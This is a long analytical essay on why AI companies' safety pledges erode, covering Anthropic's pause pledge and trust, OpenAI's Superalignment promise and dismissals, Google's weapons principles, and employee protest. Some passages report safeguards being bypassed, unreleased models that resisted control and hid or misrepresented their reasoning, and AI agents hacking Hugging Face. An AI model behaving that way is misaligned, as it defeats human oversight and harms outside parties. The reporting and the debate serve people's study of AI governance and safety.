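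Habryka questioned how much the result was worth, since he believed a determined person could get around the safeguards in about ten hours. His example involved a chemical weapon, which the safeguards did not cover. The people behind that example later got past the biological filters too, after about 40 hours of work, and reported the weakness, which has since been fixed. So the policy probably pushed Anthropic to build better safeguards, even if they were far from impenetrable. Meeting that goal took effort and annoyed some customers, but did not require the company to stop competing.

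### Can a company break a promise it may rewrite?

On a literal reading, Anthropic promised to follow whichever version of its policy was in force and to change it only through the agreed procedure. It could break that promise by training a model that the current version prohibited, or by changing the policy without the board's approval. Openly replacing the policy through that procedure would not break the promise.

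Habryka answered with an analogy. Suppose a website's privacy policy says that it will never share users' private messages, and its owner scolds anyone who doubts this. A week later, he uses a clause that lets him change the policy and sends the messages to strangers. His users would feel betrayed even though he had followed the policy, because they had wanted to know what would happen to their messages, not what the policy said that week.

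The literal reading also makes the escape clause pointless. In 2024, Anthropic said that it might lower its safeguards if a rival created a serious risk, and that it would then admit the danger and lobby for regulation. If it could simply delete the requirement, it never needed to meet those conditions. In the end, Anthropic removed the pledge without invoking the clause, so those duties never applied. In version 3.1, it says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others move ahead without strong safeguards, has not yet arisen. The new policy does require it to explain, if it goes ahead with a high-risk model, what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

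Even so, Anthropic never hid its power to amend the policy. The published text gave readers fair warning that the pledge might change, though the first version gave them reason to expect small changes. People have a much stronger complaint if an employee personally assured them that the company would pause. It is probably fairest to say that Anthropic followed its written procedure but broke the promise that many of its staff had led people to believe it was making.

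Karnofsky objected to the idea that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, because he had started pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and the change took a year. That delay is a real obstacle, but it came from inside Anthropic. Outsiders had no part in the decision and could object only afterward.

When a company may rewrite its own pledge, peers can still compare its conduct with the version in force and check that it publishes changes before they take effect. They can also insist on accurate language, which would stop the company from gaining the trust that a binding promise earns while keeping the freedom to change its mind. Habryka and Mowshowitz both objected when Anthropic's staff described the new policy as a set of commitments, and wanted them to describe what the company intended to do instead.

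A company that wanted people to rely on its pledge could give up some of that freedom, for example by requiring the trust's consent to weaken a safeguard, or by giving six months' notice before such a change takes effect. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's board approved version 3.0 very shortly before its release. With a notice period, staff, customers and legislators could have responded while the pause pledge still applied, though that might not have saved it.

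## How do factions inside a company affect how long a commitment lasts?

When a company can rewrite its own pledge, how long the pledge lasts depends partly on who has influence inside the company. Employees and executives often form factions, groups that share an aim and compete with others over the organisation's decisions. At an AI developer, one faction might put safety research first while another pushes for faster product launches. Many employees want both and don't belong to either faction.

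### How a pledge loses its supporters

Factions can shorten the life of a pledge in four steps:

1. A faction has unusual influence for a while, perhaps because the company needs its members' skills or wants to reassure governments after a scare. It uses that influence to win a pledge.
2. The pledge needs upkeep. Somebody has to run the tests, pay for the computers and argue against weakening the text. This work usually falls to the people who wanted the pledge, so it depends on their staff, their budget and their say over amendments.
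3. The balance shifts because members of the faction leave or the company hires many people who joined for other reasons.
4. The company revises its policy or its budget, and the new majority deletes the pledge, reinterprets it or stops paying for it.

Growth can shift the balance between factions even if nobody leaves or changes their mind. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 employees want a strict pledge on testing. The company then hires 900 more people, 90 of whom agree. The pledge now has 130 supporters, but their share of the staff has fallen from 40% to 13%.

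A small faction can be powerful if the company can't replace its members, but this influence lasts only while they stay. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the best researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety to keep such people. Researchers and other employees also claimed some credit for OpenAI's shift from resisting regulation to working with legislators in several states. OpenAI's spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its positions.

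A faction that controls procedure can have more influence than a larger one. In the psychologists' association, most of the members who voted opposed their officials' position on interrogations, but the officials had drafted the guidelines and handled the complaints.

### The departures of 2020

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, it created a business arm that could take outside investment, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues in 2020, and seven of those who left founded Anthropic the next year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that the seven were still together more than five years later and had at times diverged from other companies to pursue their own vision of AI safety.

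Their exit presumably weakened the people at OpenAI who shared that vision, but it is not a good test of how factions affect pledges. OpenAI's main pledge at the time, made in its 2018 charter, was to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. The charter survived the departures, but no such project had appeared, so OpenAI had not yet had to act on the pledge.

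### The letter that brought back Altman

OpenAI's July 2023 promise of computing power to its new Superalignment team is a better test. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Sutskever was also a co-founder, the company's chief scientist and one of six directors on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, so the team had an ally in the company's leadership.

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason (Fortune, 2026). Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.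 So the crisis was not simply a fight between safety and profit, although the directors most associated with safety lost.

More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed it too. Altman was back within five days, and Sutskever, Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, left the board.

The number of signatures probably overstates how many employees thought the board was wrong. Many were loyal to Altman, but they also had money at stake. Investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to survive a collapse of the company. Microsoft had offered everyone a job, which made signing less risky. An employee who privately agreed with the board had little reason to hold out once most of her colleagues had signed, because she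 might have been left at a company with no staff, no investors and worthless shares.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make employees stay. A board in this position can win the vote and still lose the dispute unless enough employees will work for his replacement.

### What became of the 20%

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their team within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The unnamed sources who told Fortune that the team never got its 20% also said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. These sources may have sympathised with the team, but Leike's public complaint supports their account.

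OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups to integrate their work more deeply. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In August 2024, Altman described the promise as a pledge of at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company.

The announcement was ambiguous enough to allow this reading, but the reading let OpenAI count safety work it would have done anyway, such as testing products before launch. Only OpenAI could do the count, and the two people best placed to dispute its figures had left by then.

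Most of this fits the four steps. An influential scientist helped to win a promise, lost his seat on the board and left, and the people who remained interpreted the promise more loosely. It is less clear whether his loss of influence caused the shortfall. If OpenAI was already refusing the team's requests before November 2023, the team never had a say over the budget, even though it had won the announcement. Leike also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time before he left, so his departure was partly a result of the faction's weakness as well as a cause of further weakness.

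### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders tried to put some control of the company beyond the reach of its staff and investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees hold special Class T shares, which let them elect some of the company's directors. The number of these directors was to grow over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees choose their own successors, so a wave of resignations or hiring at Anthropic does not change who controls the trust.

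Before it went public in November 2026, Anthropic also gave its founders more power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for investors, the trust has the general right to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, so ordinary shareholders can't outvote it however many shares they buy.

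The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the seven seats work as follows:

- The trust elects three directors directly.
- Other shareholders elect three, and the founders have most of those votes.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee of the board has to consent before anyone can appoint or remove that director. The founders are expected to control the committee.

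The trust can therefore fill only three of the seven seats without the founders' agreement, one short of a majority. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, said in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) that the changes had "watered down" the trust's authority but had not fundamentally changed how the company is governed. The trust also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It would have to rely on the directors it elected to do so.

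The trust itself is not permanent either. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the new arrangements as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's rules allow roughly what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when a popular chief executive and his staff defeated the board that was supposed to restrain him.

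Such a rule has advantages, because trustees can make mistakes, and if nobody could overrule them, a few unelected people could wreck a company. Fried made a similar objection to the independent board that Unilever accepted when it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. He told Fortune that the board's members could do what they wanted, however much it cost Unilever, and were hard to remove. After the board stopped sales in Israeli settlements, several American states withdrew pension money from Unilever. But even this unusually independent board could not protect its decision, because Unilever later sold the Israeli business to a local company over the board's objections.

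Turnover can also change the mix of views among the trustees. Of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on how to make AI systems do what people intend, left in 2024. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees in October 2026 as the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with broad experience might be better at judging executives, but they might also depend on those executives to explain a technical dispute.

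The balance will shift again when the founders leave. Their controlling share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained at Anthropic for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will then serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size. If one group is elected each year, a new faction would normally need two elections to win a majority, giving the pledge's supporters time to organise.

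None of this prevents Anthropic from changing a particular promise. The trust already existed when the board dropped the pause pledge. Trustees have a say in who runs the company, but the people they help choose can still decide that a pledge no longer serves the company's mission.

### Officers and committees

A trust or board meets only occasionally, so a company also needs someone to apply its pledge day to day. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models, handles reports of violations and tells the board about breaches. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over the job that month from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder.

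A founder who oversees a company's safety commitments is harder to pressure than a junior compliance officer, but he also helps run the company and is unlikely to resist a change that the other founders want. When Anthropic dropped the pause pledge in 2026, Kaplan, a co-founder, defended the decision in public. An officer from outside the founding group might be more willing to object, but the company could replace her more easily.

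OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee shortly after it dissolved the Superalignment team. Altman was a member at first but left in September 2024, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management and gave it the power to delay a release. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the company's directors.

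The nonprofit has more formal control over OpenAI's board than the trust has over Anthropic's. But when the new structure began, all of the nonprofit's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except for Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the safety committee. If the same people sit on both boards, the nonprofit is unlikely to overrule the company, because its directors would be reversing their own decisions.

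| Safeguard | Who appoints its members | Who can remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | The existing trustees | A large enough majority of stockholders |
| Anthropic's scaling officer | The company | The company, or the board by amending the policy |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | The existing directors | The same directors, within limits agreed with two state attorneys general |
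| OpenAI's safety committee | The nonprofit board | The nonprofit board, within the same limits |

All four safeguards make it harder for a new faction to change a commitment quickly. To protect it for longer, its guardians would need to be appointed by people who would not gain from weakening it. Anthropic's trust comes closest, because its trustees own no shares and choose their own successors, but stockholders can still change the trust's powers.

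### Divisions over further training

By late 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about whether to train more powerful models at all. The fullest account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. According to these sources, the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it.

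The same sources described disagreement about what to do. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the most powerful models for internal use. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

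OpenAI's spokesperson said on the record that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson, also on the record, said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. For example, the spokesperson said, Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's alignment lead had warned publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

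It is hard to tell from this reporting how large each faction is, because two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff at these companies and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist. But even people who take the danger seriously reportedly disagree about whether they can fix it, so an executive who wants to continue can find a credible researcher who supports her.

Keeping models internal could also weaken a pledge without anyone breaking it. A company that has promised only not to release a dangerous model can keep that promise while using the model to speed up its own research. A faction that wants faster research might happily accept a strict promise about releases. Outsiders would also find it harder to check how the company used a model they had never seen.

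### Would money and competition have had the same effect?

Perhaps factions made little difference, and any group running these companies would have weakened its pledges once they became hard to keep. Anthropic is the best evidence for this view. People who had left OpenAI partly over safety founded the company, and they still controlled it when it dropped its pause pledge. Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, had helped develop such policies. So the pledge lapsed because some of its supporters changed their minds, not because a commercial faction drove them out. The reasons they gave were mostly about competitors.

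Other companies had also retreated from their pause pledges by July 2026, even though they had different owners, founders and internal disputes. A shared pressure explains this more easily than separate disputes that all happened to end the same way. That pressure also seems to have continued after Anthropic protected its founders from ordinary shareholders. By Mowshowitz's count, the company has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and the founders' secure votes do not remove that obligation. He reports that, in its filing, the company rules out slowing down alone and claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own development.

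Money and competition explain the timing of events at OpenAI less well than factions do. The company dissolved Sutskever and Leike's team the week they left, though the market for AI hardly changed that week. Competition also didn't force the company to count the 20% across all its safety work, although refusing the team's requests did free chips for products. A team with an ally on the board might have won a larger share, even if it never got the full amount.

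Money also helped decide which faction won. Their shares and Microsoft's job offers gave OpenAI's staff more reason to sign the letter. Without these incentives, fewer might have signed, and the directors who dismissed Altman might have kept their seats. If so, money affected the outcome by strengthening one faction, and the two are not competing causes.

Protecting a pledge from factions can help it last longer, even if its supporters might still abandon it. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that the pledge's supporters lose control of amendments and the new majority drops it, and an independent 20% chance that it becomes so expensive that even its supporters give it up. The pledge then has a 64% chance of surviving one year (0.8 × 0.8) and a 26% chance of surviving three. A trust that completely protected the supporters' control would raise the three-year chance to 51%.

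In a fiercer race, the chance that the pledge becomes too expensive might be 50% a year. The same trust would raise the pledge's chance of surviving three years from about 6% to only 12.5%. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*) that the real test of Anthropic's public mission would come if it became costly. On these figures, a pledge in a fierce race needs something that lowers the cost of keeping it, such as a rule that also binds the company's rivals.

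## Can employees punish their company for breaking its word?

Employees rarely control their company's pledges, but they can punish it for breaking one. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between leaving an organisation one objects to, which he called exit, and protesting from within, which he called voice. An engineer who learns that her company skipped a promised safety test could resign, or she could stay and complain to her managers, sign a petition or refuse to work on the next model.

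Resignations can weaken protest within a company, because people who leave can no longer object from inside. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 employees would protest against a broken pledge. If 15 of them resign and the company replaces them with people who don't mind, it has lost 15 employees over this breach but will face only five protesters over the next one. The people who left will also find it harder to learn of another breach.

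Managers can safely ignore protesters who will never leave, so protest is most effective when employees can credibly threaten to quit. They can also use that threat more than once, unlike resignation itself.

### Leverage and its limits

Few employees can threaten to leave as effectively as AI researchers. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that good ones are worth tens of millions of dollars each and nearly irreplaceable, so a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of its best threatened to walk out. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks AI companies are afraid their staff will decide the company is the bad guy, which would also make recruitment harder.

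A company can still defeat such a threat by paying some employees to stay. Suppose breaking a pledge would gain it 100, and losing any one of ten leading researchers would cost it 15. If all ten would leave, the company would lose 150, so it is better off keeping the pledge. But it could offer each of them a bonus worth 5 to stay. If six accept, it pays 30 in bonuses and loses 60 from the four who leave, so it still gains 10 by breaking the pledge. Each researcher may also hope that the others will resign so that she doesn't have to, which is second-order free riding again.

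Equity makes leaving more expensive. Developers pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, only after a set time at the company. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Few people will give up that much, and employees whose shares have already vested lose money if a protest lowers the company's value.

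Confidentiality duties make it hard for employees to tell outsiders what a company has done. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned of serious risks in an open letter, but Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories offered few details. They had blamed confidentiality agreements for keeping them quiet. Leaking anonymously is also riskier for employees who have first raised their concerns inside the company. Alexander points out that a company can easily guess who leaked a document if one employee had recently complained about what it describes.

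Researchers can move to a rival, which makes a threat to leave more believable but can also leave the company with fewer critics. Jan Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, and around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by that August, according to Fortune (2024). In another Fortune (2024) article, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of OpenAI's governance team, described a "chilling effect" on those still trying to publish research about the risks of AI. Moving also does little to enforce safety pledges if the new employer later weakens its own, as Anthropic did.

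Finally, staff often disagree about what is worth punishing. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to quit, the largest such threat in the industry so far. They did it to bring back their chief executive, not to enforce a promise.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google's employees won the clearest victory by speaking out. Under a contract called Project Maven, Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018, employees published an open letter in The New York Times asking the company to stop. JS Tan, a labour organiser who co-wrote a history of such campaigns, tells Smith in *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* that the exposure forced Google not to renew the contract.

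Google then published principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The protest also led the company to drop its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract that year.

The pledge lasted less than seven years. On 4 February 2025, Google published new principles that no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and co-wrote the announcement, later told an interviewer that the principles had not changed, because the benefits of a project still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. But employees can show that their company broke a ban on weapons much more easily than they can prove that an executive weighed benefits and harms badly.

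In early 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. About 250 Google employees petitioned Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to stop any deal that allowed autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon after refusing similar terms. Some Pentagon officials reportedly became warier of relying on Google as a result. In April, more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work.

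Google signed a classified contract that month. According to press reports, it allows "any lawful government purpose". It also says that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over the government's decisions. The protests may have caused some hesitation in Washington, but they did not change what Google did.

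A few employees resigned. One was Sofia Liguori, who had worked on electricity grids at Google DeepMind for three years, according to HR NEWS. After learning about the company's military contracts, she stayed for another year to organise. She helped arrange a demonstration outside the London office in February 2026 and used sick leave and holiday to stop work in protest at the Pentagon contract. When she left in October, she concluded that petitions had not been enough and that she and her colleagues should have gone on strike.

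### Why the pledge did not last

The 2018 protesters had an easier target because they objected to one contract, which Google could let expire to satisfy them. When Google removed the pledge in 2025, employees could see the change, but it did not come with a weapons contract that they could refuse to work on. When one arrived more than a year later, they no longer had a company promise to cite against it.

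Google had also become more willing to punish protesters. Tan says technology executives sympathised with activist staff at first, but grew tired of being told how to run their businesses and began to retaliate. Mass layoffs after the pandemic then made all staff easier to frighten. In April 2024, Google fired about 28 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. A campaign group says the total eventually reached about 50. Google said the workers had occupied offices and made colleagues feel unsafe. Some of the fired workers said many of those dismissed had never entered the buildings.

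Refusing the government had also become riskier. After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other customers. Google's managers could reasonably expect similar treatment if they refused, and they could expect competitors to take the work.

Staff agreed less about the aim than the petitions might suggest. Liguori saw broad support inside Google DeepMind for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But she found colleagues much more divided over military work in general, because many thought the West had to defend itself against Russia and China. Google could therefore lose one side's support without losing most of its researchers.

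All of this mattered more because Google could change the pledge employees had won in 2018 without their consent and without notifying them. To keep it, employees had to stay ready to protest, while executives could wait for a favourable moment to remove it. Google still turned down some weapons work, but it now decided case by case. In February 2026, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology, reportedly after an internal ethics review.

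The individual pledges from 2018 are a harder test, because Google could not amend them. Google DeepMind, Hassabis and Dean all signed a public statement that they would not take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. Both men stayed at Google after the contract. They could argue that its wording discourages such weapons and that Google has not agreed to build any. But Google has no right to stop the government from using its AI in such a weapon, and may never find out if it does, which weakens that defence.

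### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI once asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose shares that had already vested. An employee who resigned over a broken safety pledge would therefore have had to choose between explaining why and keeping those shares.

Vox exposed the terms in May 2024, and OpenAI withdrew them that month. InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections* cites an internal memo, seen by CNBC, showing that the company no longer forced people to make this choice.

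OpenAI probably changed course so quickly for several reasons. The terms were in writing, so the company could hardly dispute what they said. The terms also threatened the savings of everyone who worked there, including people who thought its safety work was excellent. And OpenAI could drop them without delaying a model or giving up a customer. Exposure worked here, but the case provides little evidence about whether staff could make a company keep a pause pledge.

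Former employees were still nervous. Jacob Hilton, who had worked at OpenAI, said its contracts had in the past also put employees' vested shares at risk if the company fired them for breaching confidentiality. He welcomed the withdrawal but thought people who revealed a danger might still fear dismissal or a lawsuit.

Hilton was one of the 13 people who signed the open letter of June 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'reckless' race for dominance* (2024) reports that several of those still at the company stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. The letter had four demands, which Sherry, in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, sets out:

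- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism.
- They should let staff report concerns to the board and regulators anonymously.
- They should support open criticism, provided that it protects trade secrets.
- They should not retaliate against people who go public after internal channels have failed.

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. That was much less than accepting the demands.

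### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 7 September 2026, he announced his resignation in a social media post, which was viewed more than 115 million times within days. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were trying to win the race because they trusted nobody else to win it.

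Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who by then led the company's alignment science, confirmed that he and his colleagues believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that more senior employees were more worried.

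Their support partly made up for the weakness of leaving. Coxon no longer depended on Anthropic and had given up his shares, so readers could not easily dismiss his warning as marketing. Hubinger and Marks still had access to the company's work, so they could confirm that his description was accurate and keep arguing from within.

Anthropic changed its approach to outside scrutiny but not to the AI race. Soon after the resignation, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed "pacing" the most advanced research. On 12 September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Anthropic later agreed to give METR's staff much the same access as an employee to its offices and internal tools, but not access to the designs of its models. But in its filing for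 investors, Anthropic ruled out slowing down alone.

It is hard to know how much of this Coxon caused. That July, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Coxon found METR's report on the attack alarming, and executives had the same reasons to worry. His post also drew attention from politicians. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. But Coxon was not accusing Anthropic of breaking a particular promise, so even if he caused the change, he won a new pledge rather than enforcing an old one.

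David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI had less visible results. He had helped write the company's safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he argued that a company rushing from one launch to the next could not be careful enough. He wrote that OpenAI relied on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appeared, while he wanted precautions closer to those in aviation or nuclear power.

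In a reply carried by The Indian Express, OpenAI said that it did not let its models become more capable than it could manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to. OpenAI did not announce any change of course in it. OpenAI could answer Robinson's general complaint about culture this way more easily than it could have answered an accusation that it had missed a particular test. OpenAI also lost someone who knew its framework well enough to notice when a launch departed from it.

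### Three dismissals at OpenAI

By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigation that METR carried out with Redwood Research into the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry. Jasmine Wang managed programmes for the safety team.

All three had pressed the industry to keep AI reasoning visible. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets researchers look for signs of bad behaviour. Some new designs would do more of this reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. That summer, Balesni proposed that companies agree not to pursue such designs. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the idea with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

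On 1 September, the news site The Information published details of a secret technique in OpenAI's latest model, and the company looked for the source. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some had used disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt and the three deny leaking confidential information.

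The two sides disagree about why OpenAI fired them:

| | Reason the employee reports hearing | OpenAI's public account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | He broke clear rules on sensitive information |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He broke clear rules on sensitive information |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She broke clear rules on sensitive information, though the access itself was not a problem |

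OpenAI said that all three had broken its rules more than once, that it had not approved Signal for such conversations, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The researchers said they never received a written explanation. Wang said that she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access to the inbox, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

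Nobody outside OpenAI has enough evidence to settle this. A company that believes a rival could profit from its designs has good reason to worry about messages it cannot recover. But OpenAI has not said what information each person mishandled, so its account is hard to test. Alexander infers that it probably fired people close to the leak to make a point. The company might also have found real violations and punished them more harshly because the people involved were troublesome, which would fit much of what both sides say.

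In a similar dispute two years earlier, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on it, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz summarises Aschenbrenner's claim that he had annoyed the company by sending the board a memo about its poor security. Mowshowitz warns that this is only one side of the story.

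Whatever OpenAI's motive was in 2026, firing people without a clear explanation can silence others. The three said in the letter they published on 8 October that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak up (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). An engineer who doesn't know which conversation got Korbak fired may decide to avoid evaluators. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff can talk to auditors, which would protect both secrets and employees.

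OpenAI defended the dismissals but said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included working with outside researchers and preserving people's ability to monitor models. It later announced a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood had assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. So OpenAI did not cut off outside evaluators, as the three had feared it would, but it kept some control over what the public would learn from them.

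### A letter that executives signed

Employees can reduce the risk of retaliation by acting together. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, staff from several developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help create ways to slow AI development so that safety work could keep up. WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures, and Nolan later reported over 1,300.

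Many of the people who run these companies signed as well. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Anthropic endorsed the letter and said that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. Their support made it safer for junior staff to sign and showed that the worry was not limited to a few malcontents. But the letter was not much of a threat to management, because it asked the government to act, and executives could agree without changing their own plans.

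The letter did not by itself slow any company down. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, but mainly to investigate what their models had done. On 28 August, OpenAI began to train a model that it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released. In September, Altman and Amodei adopted the letter's language, so the signatories helped to change what leaders said they wanted and may have made a later agreement easier.

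### Would a union do better?

Alexander wants employees to form lasting organisations instead of starting again with each petition. An existing group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, already supports people who are interested. He argues that these organisations need not be official unions, because US labour law also protects "concerted activity", in which two or more employees act together over their conditions at work. His account of the law can be set out as follows:

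| What employees do | What the company may do |
|---|---|
| Form a group, talk to its members and plan demands | It may not fire them for this |
| Strike over working conditions | It may not fire them for striking, but it may fill their jobs and then let them go |
| Strike over a safety issue unrelated to working conditions | It may fire them |
| Win a secret ballot for an official union | It must bargain in good faith but need not agree to anything |

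Whether the law protects employees who act together depends mainly on whether their demand concerns working conditions. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects joint action for "mutual aid or protection", and HR NEWS notes that in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the Supreme Court allowed this to cover some political advocacy related to employees' interests. A demand for whistleblower protection or more safety staff could plausibly qualify. So could a demand about automated AI research, which might replace the researchers. Alexander thinks this would be a popular issue to start with. But employees could not qualify for protection by arguing that human extinction would ruin their working conditions. Alexander explains that a general disaster counts only if it would damage working conditions more than it damaged everything else.

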